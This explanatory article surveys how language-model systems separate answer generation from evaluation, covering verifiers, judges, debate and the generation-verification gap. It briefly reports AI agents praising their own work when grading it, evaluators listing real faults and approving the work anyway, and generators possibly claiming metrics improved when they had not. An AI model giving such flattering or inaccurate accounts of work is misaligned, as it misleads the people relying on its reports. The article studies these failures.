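# Separating generation from evaluation in multi-agent language model reasoning

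## What does it mean to separate generation from evaluation?

A language model's wrong answers often read as well as its right ones. Many systems therefore use one part to produce answers and another, the evaluator, to decide which to keep, send back or throw away. The evaluator can be the same model, a different model or an ordinary computer program. Engineers now build systems this way for mathematics, software and research. The literature has several names for the two parts, including solver and verifier, generator and discriminator, and debater and judge. The degree of separation ranges from systems whose two parts have almost nothing in common to those where the same model evaluates the text a moment after producing it.

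### Models, contexts and agents

A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, yet commercial services still give varying answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to changes in server load, which affect how many requests a server processes together. That number changes the order in which the server adds numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded.

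Apart from chance, a language model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the network, which are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The context is all the text the network reads while it produces an answer, including instructions, the question, the conversation so far, and any tool results. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. A model carries nothing over from an earlier conversation unless somebody copies it into the context, so one set of weights can run as any number of agents, each with its own context. Many "multi-agent" systems use a single model with several sets of instructions.

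### The roles

A school problem in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the roles. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the task is to find the total number of gems. There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595. One agent answered 225. It let *x* be the number of rubies, wrongly subtracted 35 again when counting the emeralds, and got a total of 3*x* + 105. It then tried a few values and settled on *x* = 40, although the problem fixes the number of rubies at 140.

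The *generator* is whatever produced the 225, and the 225 with its working is a *candidate*. An *evaluator* is anything that scores, accepts, rejects or criticises a candidate, and the term covers four more specific roles.

A *verifier* labels one candidate as correct or incorrect. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that takes a problem and a solution and returns 0 or 1. A *judge* is a language model that scores or ranks candidates, or decides a debate. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) lists three common methods: scoring one output at a time, comparing two, or working through a checklist of separate criteria. A *reviewer* is a language model that writes criticism for the generator to act on. A *checker* is a program, such as a test suite, that applies fixed rules. These roles can overlap. For example, when a judge explains a low score,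 the explanation can also serve as criticism for the generator.

Verifiers also differ in how much of a candidate they assess. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) distinguishes verifiers that assess the final answer from those that assess each step of the reasoning. In the gem problem, a final-answer verifier can only mark 225 as wrong, while a step-level verifier can point to the line containing the guess of 40.

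### Degrees of separation

A generator and an evaluator can share context, weights, training data, and a specification of what counts as a right answer. The table is ordered from least to most separation.

| Evaluator | Context in common | Weights | Training data | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique in the same conversation | Everything | Same | Same | Same task, with the generator's reading of it in view |
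| Same model, fresh conversation | The candidate, and whatever else the designer passes on | Same | Same | Same task, read afresh |
| Same model, another role or instructions | The designer's choice | Same | Same | Same task, perhaps with separate criteria |
| Another model of the same family | What the designer passes on | Different | Largely the same | Same task |
| A model of another family | What the designer passes on | Different | Some overlap, usually unknown | Same task |
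| A model trained only to evaluate | Usually the problem and the candidate | Different, often from a common starting model | The starting model's data, plus labelled candidates | The rule behind the labels |
| A program | The candidate | None | None | The task as the program's author understood it |

In self-critique, the evaluator's context contains everything the generator wrote while working out its answer. When the model is asked to check its answer to the gem problem, the faulty count of emeralds is already in the context as an established step. Authorship also seems to matter. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models correct the same error far more often when it appears as someone else's text than as their own.

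Reviewing a piece of work in a fresh conversation removes the history of how it was produced. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which the same model receives only the finished piece and a standard review prompt. A long working conversation can run to 50,000 tokens or more, and the review conversation to about 5,000. But the model's weights are the same, so if the original mistake came from a general tendency to misread phrases like "35 fewer than", the model will probably repeat it in the review.

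The designer also has to decide whether the reviewer sees the original request. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, calls leaving it out "information restriction", which is meant to make the reviewer assess a piece on its own merits. This makes some sense for a tutorial that contradicts itself, but none for the gem problem, where 225 is wrong only in relation to the question.

A system's name does not always indicate how separate its evaluator is from its generator. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known case of a model criticising itself. In its published algorithm, the call that produces feedback receives only a feedback prompt, the task and the current output, while the history of drafts and criticisms goes to the call that rewrites. By the table's ordering, the critic is therefore the same model in a fresh conversation with its own instructions,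 although *Cross-Context Review* describes the method as staying within a single session.

New instructions don't change the model's weights, but they give the designer something to tune. In an account of agents that build whole web applications, Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work when asked to grade it. A separate evaluator agent was still lenient, but making it sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of itself. This took several rounds of rewriting the prompt, because early versions of the evaluator listed real faults and then approved the work anyway. The system was designed so that both agents worked from the same specification. They had the same grading criteria in the design experiments, and in the coding system they agreed in writing, before each stretch of work, on what "done" would mean. If that agreement leaves out something the user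 needed, nothing in it prompts the evaluator to check for the omission.

A model family, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3, is a group of models from one developer that share much of their training. When a large Llama 3 model checks a small one's answers, the two have different weights but are otherwise mostly alike. What counts as one family is partly a convention. Lu and colleagues, for example, put a base model and its further-trained version in different families. An evaluator from another developer should differ more from the generator, but Song points out that this guarantees neither different training data nor uncorrelated errors. Switching developers also changes the evaluator's ability, so a simple comparison of self-checking with checking by an outside model mixes the effect of ability with the effect of origin.

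Developers can also train a model specifically to evaluate, as Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues did in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They worked at OpenAI with GSM8K, their own collection of 8,500 school word problems, and their procedure had three steps:

1. Train a model from the GPT-3 family on the training problems for two passes. This is the generator.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
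3. Train a second GPT-3 model on the labelled solutions for one pass, so that it outputs the probability that a solution is correct.

This verifier is in one respect closer to its generator than an outside model would be, because both come from the same model family and the verifier is trained on the generator's output. Its training labels are also flawed, because they mark a solution as correct if it reaches the right number, even by bad reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier was often relying on coarse cues rather than checking the mathematics thoroughly.

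A program has no weights or training data to share, but it can still fail if its specification is wrong. In the gem problem, a program that only recomputes the sums in the working will pass the wrong candidate, because three times 40 plus 105 is 225, while a program that encodes the problem's three conditions will reject it. A language model may have to write that second program. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing such programs, notes that a solver needs only one valid solution, whereas a verifier must accept every valid solution and reject everything else. In one case, an agent's program rejected a permitted read-only query because the agent had left the relevant tool off a list of allowed ones.

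*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a hybrid in which six language-model roles propose checks and audit the evidence, but a fixed program computes every verdict. The roles do not share a conversation and exchange only structured records. A crash or failed audit does not count in the candidate's favour.

The table leaves out what the evaluator can look up for itself. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) runs the evaluator as a separately scheduled process that reads the company's database, version history and web analytics instead of the generator's transcript. If the generator writes that the metrics improved, an evaluator that sees only the transcript cannot tell whether they did. The evaluator in Anthropic's application builder also looked beyond what the generator wrote, clicking through the running program in a browser before grading it. This kind of access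 arguably makes the evaluator more independent than using a different model does, at least for claims that can be checked against an outside record.

### What the verdict is for

The simplest use is to select among candidates. Majority vote does this without an evaluator. The system samples several answers and returns the most common one. If five runs on the gem problem give 595, 225, 595, 560 and 595, the vote returns 595 and discards the 225 without examining it. This works when wrong answers differ from one another. If three of the five runs had misread the question in the same way, their answer would have won.

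An evaluator can pick a candidate that is in the minority. In *best-of-N*, the system generates N candidates and returns the one with the highest score; Cobbe and colleagues used 100. If only one of the five runs had reached 595, a good verifier could still have found it. A bad verifier could have scored the 225 highest, and generating more candidates creates more chances for such errors. Results with Cobbe and colleagues' smaller verifier improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then got worse, which they attributed to wrong solutions that happened to score highly. *Rejection sampling* generates candidates one at a time until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues allowed ten attempts and kept the last candidate if the verifier had accepted none. With no limit on attempts, the share of right answers approaches the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted candidates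 that are correct.

Revision uses the content of the criticism and needs only one initial candidate. A reviewer of the gem problem might write that the number of rubies is known, since 175 minus 35 is 140, and that there are twice as many emeralds. The generator then rewrites its solution with this note in its context. A mistaken criticism can lead the generator to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Madaan and colleagues prompt for feedback that names a concrete change and the exact phrase it applies to, and they stop after at most four rounds. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) calls this process an evaluator-optimizer loop. It recommends setting a quality threshold and a maximum number of rounds in advance, because an evaluator can keep finding minor faults long after the work has stopped improving. It also recommends using a fixed tool instead where one exists,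 such as a program that checks code style.

In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. In Du and colleagues' example, one agent first gave the wrong answer, 225, and the other gave 595. In the second round, the first agent adopted the other's figure of 140 rubies but still subtracted 35 from the number of emeralds, and got 560. Both answered 595 in the third round. Each agent both generated and evaluated answers, and the final answer was the one they agreed on. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) adds a separate judge. Two debaters argue opposite sides, and after each round the judge decides whether a correct solution has emerged. If the rounds run out first, the judge extracts a final answer from the debate record. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026),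 a review of 141 studies, does not count one-way feedback as debate, so its definition excludes a reviewer that only sends notes to a generator.

Finally, a verdict can serve as a training signal. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes reward models as converting candidates into numbers, which engineers can use for selection, monitoring or training the generator. Training adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A verifier's errors do more harm here than in selection, because wrongly passing the 225 during selection spoils only one answer, while repeatedly passing such guesses during training makes the generator guess more often afterwards.

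### Origins

In 2020, researchers working on collaborative storytelling ranked many outputs of one model. A year later, Cobbe and colleagues applied trained verifiers to school mathematics, which raised performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. They used separate networks for the generator and the verifier to keep the generator from overfitting, but thought that one network could in principle do both jobs. Self-Refine, in March 2023, used no trained verifier and instead gave one model three prompts. It improved results on most of the seven tasks tested, but barely on mathematics. The two debate papers followed in May. Du and colleagues presented debate as a combination of reflection and sampling from several agents, and reported better results than with either alone. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* argued that once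 a model has settled on an answer, further reflection yields no new ideas, even when the answer is wrong, and named this problem Degeneration-of-Thought.

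## Is checking an answer easier than producing one?

The oldest argument for a separate evaluator comes from the theory of computation. For many problems, nobody knows a fast way to find a solution, but there is a fast way to check one. If the same holds for language models, a model that usually fails at a problem could still pick out the rare attempt that succeeds.

### What complexity theory promises

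A program can check a filled Sudoku grid by looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box. Filling the grid can require a search, and the worst-case time for every known method grows exponentially as grids get larger. The standard example of a problem whose answers are easier to check than to find is 3SAT, where the task is to set every variable to true or false so that all the conditions in a list hold. Each condition has a form like "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Fifty variables allow about 10<sup>15</sup> assignments, but checking one takes a single pass through the list.

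Roughly speaking, computer scientists call problems whose solutions can be checked quickly NP and problems that can be solved quickly P. Most believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The quick check also works only when there is a proposed solution to check. If a 3SAT puzzle has no solution, there is no assignment to inspect, and nobody knows a method that gives a short proof of impossibility for every such puzzle. The argument that checking is easier than solving therefore doesn't extend to an evaluator that has to confirm that a problem has no solution.

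Sometimes a shortcut for checking exists but is far from obvious. Suppose someone claims that the matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*. Checking this is never harder than multiplying, as *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) points out, because one can always multiply *A* by *B* and compare. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster way. His method generates a vector *r* of random zeros and ones, computes *Br*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares that with *Cr*. For *n* by *n* matrices this takes on the order of *n*² steps, while the schoolbook product takes *n*³. A correct *C* always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability at most one half, so twenty rounds leave less than one chance in a million of missing an error.

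A small example shows why. Let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the claimed *C* has 13 as its last entry. With *r* = (1, 0), both sides equal (4, 10), because the wrong entry is multiplied by zero. With *r* = (0, 1), the sides are (6, 12) and (6, 13), which reveals the error. In general, each wrong entry in a row is multiplied by its own random bit. Whatever the rest of the row contributes, at most one of that bit's two values can make the errors cancel.

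Lu and colleagues write that verifying a matrix product offers no shortcut like the one for Sudoku. This is mathematically wrong, because Freivalds' algorithm is such a shortcut, though it saves much less work than the one for Sudoku. The claim may still be true of models, since a model that reasons in words may simply redo the multiplication. It would lose nothing by doing so on small matrices, since ten rounds of Freivalds' algorithm on a 3 by 3 product take 90 multiplications, while computing the full product takes 27.

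### Why the promise may not carry over

Complexity theory describes how the running time of the best algorithm grows with the size of the problem. A language model has only the procedures that its training produced, and each problem it meets has one particular size. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) takes this point furthest, arguing that if a model answers by approximate retrieval, recalling text that resembles the question, then the problem's complexity should not affect how well it does.

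Graph colouring tests this directly. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour, and a program can check a colouring by looping over the links. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to list the violated links in correct colourings, in colourings with one point changed to clash with a neighbour, in random colourings, and in colourings produced by a model. (The prompt also asked whether the colouring used as few colours as possible, which looping over the links cannot settle.) A follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), reports that the model's criticisms cited many links that did not exist, often instead of the link at fault. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, the model labelled only 79.1% of correct expressions as correct, although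 checking one takes just three arithmetic operations. Current models do such arithmetic far better, but the results still show that a model can be a poor checker even when checking is easy.

### Measuring the gap in a model

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the question into something measurable. Let *f* be the generator and *g* the evaluator, and let *u*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if *y* is a right answer to question *x* and 0 if it is not. The generator's accuracy *J*(*f*) is the average of *u* over questions and answers. The evaluator gives each answer a weight *w*, in the simplest case 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Multiplying the generator's probabilities by these weights, and rescaling so that they sum to one, produces a new distribution of answers, *f*<sub>*g*</sub>. The *generation-verification gap* is the improvement in accuracy:

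gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*<sub>*g*</sub>) − *J*(*f*)

Suppose a model gives 128 answers to one question and 64 are right. The evaluator accepts 60 answers, of which 48 are right. Accuracy is 50% across all the answers and 80% across the accepted ones, so the gap is 30 points. For a single question, the gap equals the covariance of *w* and *u* divided by the average of *w*, so it is positive whenever the evaluator is even slightly more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. The evaluator in the example still misjudges 28 of the 128 answers. A positive gap therefore shows that the model's verdicts contain useful information, which is a much weaker claim than that the model checks better than it answers.

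Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement. In the example, the improvement is 30 out of a possible 50, so the relative gap is 0.6. This adjustment matters for strong generators because one that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point.

Their experiments used base models, meaning models without the later training that turns them into assistants, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model produced 128 answers per question and then judged each of its own answers once. The researchers tried several forms of judging:

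- reading off the probability that the model gives to the word "Correct";
- asking it to reason first and then give a verdict or a score out of ten;
- running a knockout tournament between pairs of answers.

On two collections of mathematics problems, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly all of these methods, even though they got a fair number of answers right. The cut-off isn't sharp, since another table in the paper shows that the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 gained 3.4 points when answers were judged by the probability of "Correct". Among larger models, the relative gap under reasoned scoring rose steadily with the computation used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, while the absolute gap showed no such trend. When the researchers varied generator and evaluator separately, the gap grew with the evaluator's training computation and shrank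 with the generator's, presumably because better generators make subtler mistakes.

Sudoku is the textbook case of a problem that is easier to check than to solve, yet on 288 four-by-four puzzles, the Qwen-2 model with 7 billion parameters solved 2.1% and gained nothing from checking. At that rate, 128 attempts contain two or three correct grids on average, so a competent checker would have had correct answers to find. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8%, and filtering added 17 points. Song and colleagues suggest, as a guess after the fact, that most models had seen plenty of mathematics being checked during pre-training, but little Sudoku. If they are right, a model's ability to check depends on what it has practised, and the formal ease of a check matters only once the model can carry it out.

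The gap can also shrink with training. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Something similar may have happened to newer models on a larger scale. Lu and colleagues found hardly any gain when Qwen3 and DeepSeek models judged their own answers, and they suspect that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for older model families.

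### Facts

Checking a trivia answer seems no easier than producing one, because a model either knows the year of a battle or doesn't. Song and colleagues' results fit this. On 3,610 factual questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering answers by each model's own verdicts changed accuracy by less than one point at every model size.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, did find a gap for facts, but only in a certain range of exposure. To control what the models had seen, they invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They then trained eight models from four families on these sentences alone. As training went on, they asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the right cure and to reject a wrong one. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before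 they could produce it, and went through three regimes:

1. After very little exposure, a model can neither state the fact nor recognise it.
2. After somewhat more, it verifies the fact well above chance but can hardly ever state it. This is where the gap is.
3. After enough exposure it can do both, and the gap closes.

One small model, Phi-4 Mini, never left the second regime. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, with no visible change when the gap opened or closed. A plausible reason for the order is that verifying only requires choosing between yes and no, while stating a name requires getting a whole sequence of tokens right.

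The same pattern appeared in commercial models. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models did best on recent and widely reported facts, and lottery numbers did not reach the third regime for any year. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted a true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If Alice remembers the score correctly and Bob doesn't, and the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's in 2.4% (0.20 × 0.12). In the rest it accepts both or neither.

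Comparing 50% with an average of 84% overstates the verifier's advantage, because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces the correct basketball score. If accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores 0% and a perfect record scores 100%, the verifier's 84% becomes 68%, which is still above 50%.

*Mind the Gap* may have found no gap because its evaluators judged a different kind of candidate. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, so the wrong ones were answers the model had already found plausible. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the false candidate themselves, and a model may find someone else's error easier to reject. A general trivia set probably also mixes facts from all three regimes, which would dilute a gap that exists only in the middle one. Song and colleagues' result is the closer guide for a system that selects among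 a model's own answers, while Davidson and colleagues' result is closer for one that checks claims from outside.

Models also recognize a fact for longer than they can recall it, which is a problem when the fact changes. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined slowly. When they changed a fact by giving the disease a new cure, the models stated the new cure but confirmed both the new and the old one. An evaluator like this will accept an outdated answer.

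### Learning to check without learning to produce

These experiments show the two abilities coming apart, but leave open whether a model could learn to check a kind of answer that it never learns to produce. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that it can, in a setting where this seems unlikely. An ordinary, or explicit, reward model adds a small extra output to a language model, which turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a score. An implicit reward model has no such output. Its score is the amount by which training has raised the probability of the answer:

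*r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln [π(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)]

Here π is the trained model, π<sub>ref</sub> is the model before training, and β is a constant. Raising an answer's score means making the model more likely to write it. Some researchers had therefore supposed that an implicit reward model must learn to generate right answers in order to recognise them, and that this is why such models tend to be less accurate than explicit ones.

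The theorem shows that a model can verify answers without being able to produce them. A reward model is a verifier with margin δ if it scores every right answer at least δ above every wrong one. An implicit reward model can meet this condition even though its total probability of writing a right answer has grown by no more than a factor of *e*<sup>δ/β</sup>. For example, if we multiply the probability of every right answer by that factor, leave the wrong answers alone, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one, the scores of right and wrong answers differ by exactly δ. But if the model originally had one chance in a trillion of writing a right answer, and δ equals β, it now has fewer than three in a trillion, so it can verify perfectly but will practically never produce a solution.

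This proves that such a model exists, but not that training will produce it. To test whether it does, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Finding one is hard unless P equals NP, but checking one only requires following the route. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of routes in which only one was a valid cycle. On new networks, the implicit reward model scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, and the explicit one did so 98.0% of the time. When used to generate cycles, the implicit model produced no correct ones, even for networks in its training data. The wrong routes came from the researchers' own data set, so the test doesn't show how the model would handle the plausible mistakes of a strong generator.

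In practice, learning to check answers often helps models produce them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models. One version was rewarded for solving mathematics problems, and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Across six benchmarks, the versions trained to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, averaging 21.7% against 20.2% for the smallest model and 38.4% against 38.9% for the largest. The versions trained to judge also wrote much shorter solutions.

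Training in solving did less for judging. Chen and colleagues tested this on another model's solutions:

| Model | Judging accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to generate better answers does not make it better at verifying them. The results for the two smaller models fit this conclusion, but the largest model's verification improved by over four points after training only on solving problems, nearly as much as after training on judging answers.

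### Models that produce what they cannot assess

An objection to the whole argument is that language models may find producing an answer easier than checking one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) observes that people usually understand a kind of work before they can produce it at an expert level. Models learn by reproducing expert text, so they may learn to produce such work without understanding it. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story about friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house, but when asked about it, answered that they had sketched only one design.

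One study used 13 language datasets to compare GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people at writing answers and at choosing the right answer from a list. On ten of the datasets, at least one model matched or beat the people at writing but did worse than them at choosing. When GPT-4 had to choose the right summary of a news article, it scored 100% if the wrong options were obviously off topic but 19% if they were subtly wrong.

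An evaluator has to reject subtly wrong options, so the drop counts against using models as judges, or at least it did in 2023. But the paradox compares models with people. It holds if a model chooses less well than a person who writes equally well, even if the model chooses better than it writes. The study's own image experiments are an example. Models picked out the right picture less often than people did, which the researchers count as support for the paradox, but more often than the image generator produced a right one.

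*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh et al., 2024) compared how well the same models answer questions and judge answers. GPT-4 answered 88% of 905 trivia questions correctly but judged other models' answers correctly only 80% of the time on average. Most of the shortfall came from one weak model, Vicuna-13b, whose often muddled answers GPT-4 judged with 64% accuracy. PaLM-2, an older Google model, was better at judging (70%) than at answering (66%). All three models tested as evaluators misjudged between 10 and 20% of answers to questions they had themselves answered correctly.

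If a question has a single right answer and an evaluator can solve it, the evaluator can always check a proposed answer by solving the question again and comparing, just as one can check a matrix product by recomputing it. The prompt in this experiment allowed only a verdict in reply, so the model could not write out its own answer first. Part of the paradox may therefore come from the prompt.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example, and misclassified about 28% of the examples they were shown. Recognising examples is therefore easier than producing them by raw error rate, but looks harder after adjusting for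 guessing, which would get half the classifications right. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. This is incoherent as understanding, but a system with a separate evaluator could use the model's ability to recognise its mistake.

Results from more recent models mostly suggest that checking is easier. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in olympiad solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model then marked its own solutions. On nearly every problem, the share of steps that a model marked correctly was higher than the share it had got right. This result is real but modest, because a model that approved every step would mark correctly the same share that it had got right. To exceed that share, it has to reject more wrong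 steps than correct ones.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that, on its simplest tasks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus judge whether an answer is acceptable with 93 to 96% accuracy. When they have to list the acceptable answers, GPT-5.1 scores 26 points lower and Claude Opus 8 points lower. A model that writes an answer key for a checker has to make such a list. The models worked with their reasoning switched off, so these figures may understate what they can do. In a further test, GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 67 to 98%.

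How well a model checks answers still seems to depend on how well it solves problems. When Pandit and colleagues ranked their evaluators, the order roughly followed mathematical ability. The weaker evaluators rarely rejected a correct step, but they also accepted almost all the wrong ones.

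## How accurate must an evaluator be to help?

An evaluator helps if it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. How much it helps depends partly on how often the generator is right, so an evaluator that is useful on easy problems can be nearly useless on hard ones.

### Precision and verifier gain

Let *p* be the generator's accuracy, the share of its candidates that are right. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right candidates that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Of all the candidates, a share *p* × TPR are right and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*) × FPR are wrong and accepted. Precision, the share of accepted candidates that are right, is therefore:

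precision = *p*·TPR / (*p*·TPR + (1 − *p*)·FPR)

Lu and colleagues introduced *verifier gain* in their study of 37 models. It is the verifier's precision minus *p*, and it measures the improvement from sampling until the verifier accepts a response, with no limit on attempts.

If a generator is right 40% of the time, 400 of its 1,000 candidates are right. A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 accepts 360 of those and 180 of the 600 wrong ones. So 360 of the 540 accepted candidates are right, which is a precision of 0.667 and a gain of 0.267 over the generator's accuracy of 0.4.

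On harder problems, the generator might be right only 1% of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, 10 would be right, and the same verifier would accept 9 of them along with 297 of the 990 wrong ones. Only 9 of the 306 accepted candidates would be right, so precision would be about 0.03 and the gain 0.02.

The formula is Bayes' rule, which is simpler in odds form. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by TPR/FPR, which is 3 for this verifier. Odds of 2 to 3 become 2 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 1 to 33. A verifier would need a ratio of 99 to reach even odds on the hard problems. Nearly all of that increase has to come from rejecting more wrong candidates, since raising the TPR from 0.9 to 1 lifts the ratio only from 3 to 3.3. With the TPR at 0.9, the verifier could accept at most nine of every thousand wrong candidates.

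The gain is also small when the generator is nearly always right. At *p* = 0.95, this verifier adds about three points. Its gain is largest at *p* ≈ 0.37, so the 40% example is close to its best case.

Real judges can be much worse than the one in the example. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.8. With a generator that is right 40% of the time, such a judge would have a precision of 55%.

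### When averages mislead

The formula holds for a single problem or a set of equally hard problems. It can be very inaccurate when applied to the average of a set whose problems vary in difficulty.

Suppose the generator is right 79% of the time on half the problems and 1% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 40%, and precision across the pooled candidates is still 0.667. But if the system samples each problem until the verifier accepts an answer, 92% of the accepted answers are right on the easy half and only 3% on the hard half. The average is 0.474, so the gain is 0.074, not the 0.267 that the pooled precision would suggest.

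The pooled figure is too high for a user who wants one answer to every problem. That user weights all problems equally, but pooling weights each problem by its number of accepted candidates, most of which come from easy problems. Given 1,000 candidates each for an easy problem and a hard one, the verifier accepts 774 for the easy problem and 306 for the hard one. Pooled precision suits a different task, such as making one attempt at each problem and keeping only the answers the verifier accepts.

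The verifier's error rates can also vary with question difficulty. Iyengar tested this on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by predicting how much a system would gain from taking the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of using one call. With 64 candidates per question, the predicted gain was 10 points using judge error rates averaged over all questions, and 4.6 points using each question's own error rates. The actual gain was 4.8 points.

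### A limited number of attempts

Verifier gain assumes that the system can keep sampling. With at most *N* attempts, and counting it as a failure if the verifier accepts nothing, Iyengar's formula for the chance of returning a right answer is:

success = precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>)

Here *s* is the share of all candidates that the verifier accepts. In the first example, *s* is 0.54, and the success rate is 36% with one attempt, 53% with two and 65% with five. One attempt with the verifier is worse than the generator's 40% alone, because the verifier rejects a tenth of the right answers and there is no second attempt to replace them.

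Iyengar found the same effect with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. With one attempt per bug, the agent fixed 32.5% of them. When a language-model verifier had to approve the patch first, the figure fell to 25.1% because the verifier rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches. Iyengar's planning method uses a small labelled sample to set how strict the verifier is. It used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

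### Coverage and selection

*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct. *Selection* means picking a correct candidate when there is one. The success rate is coverage multiplied by the share of covered problems on which selection succeeds.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can generate correct answers to far more problems than common selection methods can pick them out for. They used a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to sample 10,000 solutions to each of 128 problems from MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They tried three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the accuracy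 of the method that improved most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Voting stalls because a right answer that turns up three times in 10,000 attempts adds to coverage but will never win a vote. The reward model could in principle have identified such answers, but it did not.

Brown and colleagues had more success on tasks with automatic tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of bug reports, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. They used the same tests to select the successful attempts and to grade them, so the 56% is coverage, which is what a developer would get with a perfect evaluator.

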